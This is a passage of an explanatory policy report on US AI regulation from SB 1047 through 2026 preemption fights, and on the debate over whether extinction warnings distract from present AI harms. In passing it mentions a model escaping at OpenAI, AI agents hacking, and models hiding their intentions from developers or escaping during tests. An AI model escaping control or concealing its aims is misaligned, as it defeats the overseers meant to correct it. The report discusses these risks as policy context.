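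Even so, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, was pleased. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) quotes him describing the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and reports that he asked Congress for enough money and authority to carry it out. The institute might have disappeared in the preceding months, so its survival with a mandate to test models for weapons risks was probably better than he had expected. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, took the new name more seriously. He saw a move towards speed and competition with other countries, and away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, so on his reading both camps had lost something.

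The two renamings offer some evidence on Albergotti's fear that work against bioweapons would suffer if it shared a label with disputes about diversity. Both governments dropped or redefined their work on fairness, and both kept testing whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. That fits his advice to keep the subjects apart. But governments have always cared about weapons and might have protected this work under any name. Loss of control is a better test of whether a narrow definition protects the catastrophic-risk camp's concerns, because no ministry is dedicated to it. The British government, which still listened to Bengio, kept loss of control on its agenda, but the official American list dropped it even though bias was no longer there to discredit it.

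A year later NIST also took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advise it on measurement. The National (2026) gives the official reason as "newly expanded goals", including innovation and AI adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the consortium's six current task groups, including one for chemical and biological security and one for "bias and limitations of generative tools". NIST had not made clear whether the bias group would study discrimination, the "ideological bias" mentioned in its 2025 instructions, or both.

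## American AI laws, from California's SB 1047 to the fight over federal preemption

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most of America's binding rules come from the states. A state legislature can pass separate bills on discrimination, faked images and bioweapons, so the two camps need not argue over a single list of risks. California did roughly this in 2024, but its governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Since 2025, Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws wholesale, which is called preemption, and people from both camps have joined to resist them.

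### A bill about catastrophe

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". Lovely (2024) reported in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that no known model had crossed the bill's computing threshold by August 2024.

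The bill was about "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- Somebody makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a model's help and causes mass casualties.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for one, and the attack causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- A model acts with little human oversight and does as much harm through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.
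- Something else threatens public safety just as gravely.

The clause on unsupervised models was about loss of control. A court would have asked what crime a person would have committed by doing the same thing, so it would not have had to decide whether a machine can intend anything. Discrimination, faked pornography and unlicensed copying almost certainly did not count as critical harm, however many people they hurt.

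Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm. Before release, it had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

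The attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. A company that had spent $100 million on computing power would therefore risk up to $10 million for a first violation. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety.

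If SB 1047 had become law, developers would have had to report incidents even if they had not released the model involved. An escape like OpenAI's in 2026 could have triggered this duty if it had demonstrably made a critical harm more likely. The EU's AI Act might not cover such an escape because it exempts research.

A nine-member board would have approved changes to the computing threshold. The bill reserved seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, among others, but none for experts in discrimination, labour or copyright. The part of the bill closest to AI ethics was CalCompute, a planned public computing service that would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to the big cloud companies.

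### Why an actors' union backed it

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 22-word statement, co-sponsored it through its lobbying arm. But two other co-sponsors, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California, came from outside the narrow movement. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, told Lovely that the question behind the bill was "Who decides?", because the people then setting AI safety standards could "fit in a minivan". Gebru and her colleagues had made much the same complaint in their reply to the pause letter.

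SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and performers, was a surprising supporter of SB 1047. It was tracking 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly on digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union backed that did not directly concern its industry. More than 125 Hollywood figures, including Ava DuVernay and Pedro Pascal, also signed a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, which said the bill was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

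Their reasons varied. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board, had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, in which AI was a main obstacle. He called performers "the canaries in the coal mine". The comedian Adam Conover considered talk of a robot uprising mostly marketing, but thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people didn't have to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support the bill.

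Other groups with no history in the catastrophic-risk camp joined them. The Service Employees International Union supported the bill. The National Organization for Women also wrote to Newsom (*Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*). Accountable Tech (2024), which campaigns against the power of technology companies, called the bill a landmark.

More than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter supporting the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI and accused it of violating its own safety procedures, particularly liked the bill's protection for whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) connects this clause with the Google employees who spoke out after the company parted with the leaders of its Ethical AI team. The clause would have given little protection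 to Gebru, one of those leaders, because it covered employees who reported violations of the bill or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and her paper was about biased text and carbon emissions.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate serious AI risks because they were a matter of national security. Others feared the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and change, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, but Meta also worried that they would be liable for what others did with their models. Some opponents said the bill could send start-up founders to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but the perjury penalty applied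 to developers who lied to the state. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* counts the jail claim among four significant false claims, and finds that legislators changed the bill partly to answer objections based on them.

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the proposed regulation premature. The company then offered to support the bill if it was amended, above all to stop the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of the amendments. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* lists Anthropic as the most prominent developer to endorse the amended bill.

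### Did the bill aim at the wrong harms?

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, wrote that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) quotes her list of "demonstrable" risks that the bill largely ignored: misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Andrew Ng, who had doubted in 2023 that AI could cause extinction, likewise told Goldman that he would love to see rules against deepfake pornography (*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024).

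Lofgren's list resembled the concerns of AI ethics researchers, but people closer to that tradition criticized the bill more mildly. In ABC News' *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, praised the bill's preventive approach but said it did nothing about biased algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers accountable, but objected that the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies and groups of researchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the bill too narrow in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, but still supported it.

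The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure of training data, had also admired the original version of SB 1047, although that version did not cover the subject. In Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, the coalition explains that it lost faith in the bill because lobbyists had weakened it. Kokotajlo might have shared this complaint.

These are only a few people, but their positions differ from the reply to the pause letter, which had attacked the letter's signers' whole view of AI. Myers West and Marcus wanted other laws in addition to SB 1047, while Lofgren, who made the "wrong harms" objection more sharply than either of them, wanted the bill defeated. Lovely points out that Lofgren had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology and venture capital donors, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties are a reason to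 check her argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

Wiener answered that "you can't do everything in one bill". The Nation (2024) compared the objection to rejecting a bill about wildfires because it ignores floods. The comparison works if legislators have time for both, as they did in California. Newsom signed 19 other AI bills that year, including two on deepfakes and one that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The comparison would be weaker in Congress, which had passed almost nothing on AI and might pass only one law in a decade.

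Lofgren applied the word "demonstrable" to discrimination and lost jobs, which she contrasted with catastrophe. A year later, Howard Lutnick applied the same word to cyberattacks and weapons.

### Large models or risky uses

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to choosing which models to regulate by the cost and amount of their computing. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, so the bill could give people a false sense of security.

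He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A large model would face strict rules even when used for the most basic functions. AI ethics researchers usually judge risk by how a system is used, which suits the harms they study. A small program that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a large one, and it is risky because an employer relies on it.

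The argument is much weaker for bioweapons. A terrorist would not need a system installed in a high-risk setting. He could use an ordinary chatbot, since explaining chemistry is one of its basic functions. The danger depends on what the model can do, which in 2024 was closely tied to the computing power used to train it. The risk of losing control also depends on capability, since a capable model could escape during a test, before anyone had put it to use.

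Newsom had a better point about small models, because the computing power needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. SB 1047 let a state agency update the computing threshold from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million minimum in law, adjusted only for inflation. A model that cost less than that to train would have stayed exempt indefinitely, even if it could design a pathogen. But that is a reason to extend the bill to more models, which its opponents in industry would have liked even less. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Newsom did not deny in his veto message that SB 1047 was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful future models.

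The message also relied on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, a few months before the Trump administration turned against it.

Shortly before the veto, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, with the union's leaders beside him. A contact of the celebrities who signed the letter told The Verge that some of them felt he had "played them". They suspected that he had satisfied performers on their own issue to make it easier to reject the bill they called "the big one". Whether or not he intended this, SAG-AFTRA's leaders still pressed for SB 1047.

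### What SB 53 kept

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and based mainly on transparency. Legislators had weakened it further by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same document. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

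| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
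| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |

SB 53 kept the focus on catastrophe, requiring companies to report incidents such as loss of control over a model. A coalition of civil society groups, unions, safety organisations and Anthropic supported it, even though it did not address bias or copyright.

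Some safety advocates then worried that Congress would adopt SB 53 as the national rule and forbid states to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in its model. The group wrote this in November, during the second of three federal attempts at preemption in a single year.

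### Ninety-nine to one

The first attempt at federal preemption came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that a patchwork of state laws would help China. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the provision to federal broadband money, so states with AI rules would risk losing it.

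On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the agreement, since the provision had already lost the support it needed and even Cruz voted to remove it. But it had lost that support because so many people with little else in common objected.

| Opponent | Main concern | Reason for opposing preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | Catastrophe as well as present harms | Only states seemed ready to bind the developers of the most advanced models. |
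| AI Now Institute | Corporate power and bias | People already harmed by AI would lose the few protections they had. |
| Common Sense Media | Children | States were acting on chatbots and social media while Congress was not. |
| SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign | Performers and other creators | The ban threatened state laws on digital copies of a person's voice or face. |
| The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers | Jobs | States would be unable to set rules for driverless trucks and other automation. |
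| Steve Bannon | Workers and the power of technology companies | He did not want companies he distrusts to escape control. |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights | Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years. She had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision. |
| Elizabeth Warren | Consumers | She regarded the ban as a gift to the largest technology companies. |

Dario Amodei also opposed the ten-year ban, as too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast.

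A ban on all state AI laws threatened whichever law each of these people cared about, so they could oppose it together without agreeing on what is wrong with AI. This made the alliance much easier to form than one in favour of a law, where somebody has to choose which harms to address first.

The second attempt came in November, when Republican leaders in the House considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. The same kinds of opponents objected, as did many state officials from both parties, and the leaders left preemption out of the bill in early December.

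On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge them in court, and other agencies to use federal funds as leverage. It also asked the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. Its main example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it claimed pushed AI models towards false answers. The order therefore threatened the present-harms camp at least as directly as it threatened people who fear catastrophe.

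### Exemptions for children and creators

Supporters of preemption saw that the coalition combined separate interests, and they tried to win some of its members over with concessions. In late June 2025 Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who cared about child safety and Nashville's musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects musicians against imitation of their voices. The compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses.

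Under the compromise, even exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and opponents expected companies to use that phrase to challenge almost any of them. Blackburn withdrew her support after about a day, saying the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass its own protections before it blocked state laws. She then led the effort to remove the whole provision.

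In the December order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres, or a state's own purchases and use of AI. The order offered creators only a sentence in favour of respecting copyright. Common Sense Media still opposed the order.

A well-written exemption might satisfy some members of the coalition more than others. Child-safety groups would be hard to satisfy because the dangers they worry about change with each product. When a teenager forms an attachment to a general-purpose chatbot, the problem may lie in how a company trained the model, so a law that protected children properly would also regulate the model. Lawyers would then argue over whether it was a child-safety law or an AI law. Unions have a similar problem because rules about automation are hard to separate from rules about AI.

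Creators are easier to detach in principle, because a state law on cloned voices is narrow and Congress could spare it without much effect on AI development. But such an exemption offers them less than it seems to, because American copyright is almost entirely federal and states have little power to make companies pay for training data, with or without preemption. A promise to respect state law would not satisfy an illustrator whose pictures are already in a training set. A federal law that required licences would tempt creators' groups far more, and they might not keep defending SB 53 if they were offered one.

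### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of unions, record companies and other groups from the creative industries, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026. About 800 people signed its statement, including the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett and members of the band R.E.M. Johansson had accused OpenAI in 2024 of imitating her voice for ChatGPT.

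The statement accuses AI companies of building their products on stolen work. The campaign wants companies to ask permission, pay for licences and let creators refuse. It cites licensing deals that some companies have already made as proof that this is practical. Its signers argued that the country could develop advanced AI rapidly while respecting creators' rights, and they did not ask anyone to slow down.

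On that last point, the campaign and the catastrophic-risk camp want different things. If a company paid for every book, picture and song in its training data, illustrators would earn income from the model, but the model would be just as capable and no easier to control. It could still help someone make a pathogen if its licensed biology textbooks covered the subject. People who share Yudkowsky's fears would therefore consider a superintelligence trained on licensed data as deadly as one trained on pirated data.

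Some of the campaign's aims would help indirectly. Proper licensing would require the records of training data that safety researchers also want. Paying for data would also make training more expensive and might slow it slightly. But the largest companies already spend so much on chips and data centres that they could probably absorb the cost, while smaller rivals and university researchers might not be able to. That would leave more power with the few companies that both camps distrust. In Europe, copyright disputes have not noticeably slowed the largest developers.

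The main benefit for the catastrophic-risk camp is political. Johansson's complaint about AI companies needs no explanation, and senators from Tennessee and California have to listen to the music and film industries. SAG-AFTRA had already shown with SB 1047 that performers would support a law that did nothing for their copyrights. There is less evidence that safety groups would support artists' causes in return, since they have seldom treated payment for artists as a priority.

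### Safety advocates look for popular support

Just after the veto, *What Comes After SB 1047?*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warned of this kind of alliance. It predicted that frustrated supporters of the bill would team up with unions and "tech 'ethics' activists", whose demands would mean far more paperwork than SB 1047. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was already using language that would suit such an alliance. His *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) said the companies believed they should "be accountable to no one" and called for laws that would hold "Big Tech" to its commitments.

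By 2026 the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, was looking for allies well beyond technology policy. In March it helped to launch the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which unions, religious leaders, Steve Bannon and left-wing activists signed. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence and also makes demands about children, concentrated power and people's control over their own lives. Tegmark argued that child safety rules could lead to broader ones. He expected that once companies had to test chatbots for harm to children before release, people would ask for tests for bioweapons risks too.

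The strategy is attractive because many more people worry about their children or their jobs than about misaligned superintelligence. The risk for the catastrophic-risk camp is that legislators who have passed a popular law on chatbots that manipulate teenagers may feel they have dealt with AI. Testing for that manipulation does not show whether a model would hide its intentions from its developers.

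Opposition to data centres fits the camp's aims better. Residents object to the noise and higher electricity bills, and in December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to new construction. People who fear superintelligence want less computing power for training, so a halt would give both groups part of what they want, at least until companies built elsewhere. The Trump administration seems to have recognised that the subject was sensitive, since its December order included data centres among its exemptions.

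### The drafts of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House draft that would override state laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the override in the 269-page draft as a freeze on state laws about AI development. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

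A freeze on rules about development should mainly threaten laws like SB 53, while rules about how people use AI, such as those on hiring software or cloned voices, should be more likely to survive. Newsom drew a similar distinction in his veto. Groups across the coalition objected to the draft for different reasons, as they had in 2025, although this distinction might have been expected to divide them. Labour unions and consumer advocates attacked the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

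Senate negotiators made a more serious offer to people who fear catastrophe. By September, they wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. These provisions resemble the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 had dropped, and they include much of what Americans for Responsible Innovation had found missing from SB 53. The draft would also override state AI laws.

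In 2025 supporters of preemption offered concessions to child-safety groups and creators. The Senate draft instead makes its offer to safety groups, which puts them in an awkward position. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might reasonably give up Colorado's discrimination law in return for a federal power to stop a dangerous model. People in the present-harms camp would see that as the betrayal they had always expected. Whether the trade is justified may depend on which state laws the final text overrides, because Congress could act to prevent catastrophe without cancelling a law about hiring software.

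The draft was one of dozens of AI bills in Congress that autumn, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so voters gave legislators no clear instruction about which harms such a standard should cover.

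## The 2026 dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In September 2026, while senators were negotiating over a federal power to block unsafe models, a researcher's resignation put the risk of human extinction from AI in the news. Critics responded that warnings of extinction draw attention and resources away from the harm AI already does. Critics of the 2023 statement on extinction had made the same claim, mostly without evidence. Some evidence now exists, but most of it is about public opinion, while much of the claim is about money and laws.

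### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. He had worked on training AI models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months or so at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

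Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

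Coxon's post soon passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Senior scientists at rival companies supported him, while a top Pentagon official rejected the warning. Paul Christiano, who defined alignment narrowly in 2018, joined OpenAI's board that week. He wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment. Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Within a week, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down.

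Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Many people still saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

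Coxon had anticipated the charge. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him insisting that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound calm in the press "express fear privately". He then told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). That is good evidence that he is sincere. It doesn't show the same for Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, but a company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product.

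### Gebru, Lennard and Futrelle

Timnit Gebru responded to the warnings on the news programme Democracy Now! on 1 October, shortly after winning a Right Livelihood Award. Two days before the interview, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies had signed voluntary safety standards. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she considers claims of existential risk overblown. She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei advertise their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they want to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

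Emily Bender had made much the same argument in May, four months before Coxon resigned. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her comment to the BBC that companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Gebru also discussed environmental harm in a November podcast. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) summarises her view that data centres do devastating environmental damage and aren't really necessary.

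The systems are unreliable, as Gebru says, but they can also be powerful. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

Two left-leaning American publications took opposite sides on 14 September. The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, in which Lennard (2026) argued that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid harms that people already know about, whether or not the executives are sincere. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

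Futrelle (2026) made the opposing case in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation. He thought the summer's hacking by AI agents had made the danger impossible to dismiss, and concluded "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". He and Lennard both distrust the AI companies, but they disagree about whether fear of AI helps the companies or gives the public a reason to restrain them.

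Gary Marcus, who had supported California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, took a position between theirs. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he called end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and said that the constant focus on them had made the situation worse. But he defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and valued the post for revealing what people inside the two companies think. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) made the more practical complaint that Coxon had not told people what to do about the risk.

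### Four claims in one

The distraction claim combines at least four claims, and somebody could accept one and reject the rest.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is limited | More coverage of one AI harm leaves less for the others | Coverage of all AI harms grows together |
| Warnings of extinction take attention from present harms | Concern, coverage or funding for present harms falls after the warnings and because of them | They hold steady or rise |
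| Companies benefit | Warnings bring companies investment or lighter rules | Warnings bring lower share prices or stricter rules |
| Policy suffers | Lawmakers drop a rule on a present harm to make room for one on catastrophe | Lawmakers pass both, or one rule serves both purposes |

In 2023, Lajoie and Sridhar, with Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, explained how extinction warnings might distract from present harms. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a popular subject becomes more popular. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which subjects lose attention as a result. A front-page story about extinction might displace one about biased hiring software, but it might equally displace a football result and make the editor more interested in hiring software the following week.

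The claim about companies appeared in Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

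In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) went through these arguments step by step, asking whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise about eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They accept that executives are prominent in the policy debate, but point out that powerful industries usually are, and that tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down risks. Whistleblowers also complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which a company that wanted to profit from fear would have had little reason to do.

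Risto Uuk and his co-authors conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean training data, which a colleague worried about AI takeover might consider wasted effort. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the analysis does not come from neutral observers.

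The events of September 2026 support both sides on whether companies benefit from extinction warnings. AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's post, as Lennard acknowledges, and investors would presumably have bought more if they had taken the warnings as an advertisement. But by the end of the month the companies' heads were at the White House to sign unenforceable standards, which fits Gebru's account better than the fall in share prices does. Even so, this administration had spent 2025 attacking "hand-wringing about safety" and was likely to offer a voluntary agreement in any case. The companies' lobbying would be better evidence if it showed that they cite extinction when they argue against liability for harm they already cause.

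### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested how extinction warnings affect public opinion. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

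One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question conflated likelihood and severity, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all of these questions.

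The table shows the difference, in scale points, between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no result for that experiment.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
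| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly increased worry about immediate harm too. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

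The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is the largest effect in the table and what we would expect if the distraction claim were true. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests so many will find a few effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect also did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, though the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because each participant rated every statement rather than just one.

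The title of their article is more confident than these results allow. In the text, they say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further than both the title and the text, citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments can't prove that extinction warnings don't distract from present harms. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years. More importantly, participants rated each risk separately, so they could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a senator with time for one hearing has to choose. In the first two experiments Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to such a choice, but they used the separate ratings to test the distraction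 claim. They also surveyed the public, whereas many critics are worried about regulators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this last point, and lists agenda-setting by institutions, funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that the experiments leave open.

### Searches, grants and laws

An analysis posted online in late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite, used evidence of other kinds. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the catastrophic-risk camp. The analysis compared the months before and after the warnings of spring 2023 on five points:

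- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. At the British summit, however, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
- **Google searches.** Searches for most present harms, and for the people and groups who work on them, held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on most of these searches. It went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer for copyright.
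- **Followers on Twitter.** Well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast as before. Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained many at about the time of the warnings.
- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million for two years, after $1 million for three years in 2021. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
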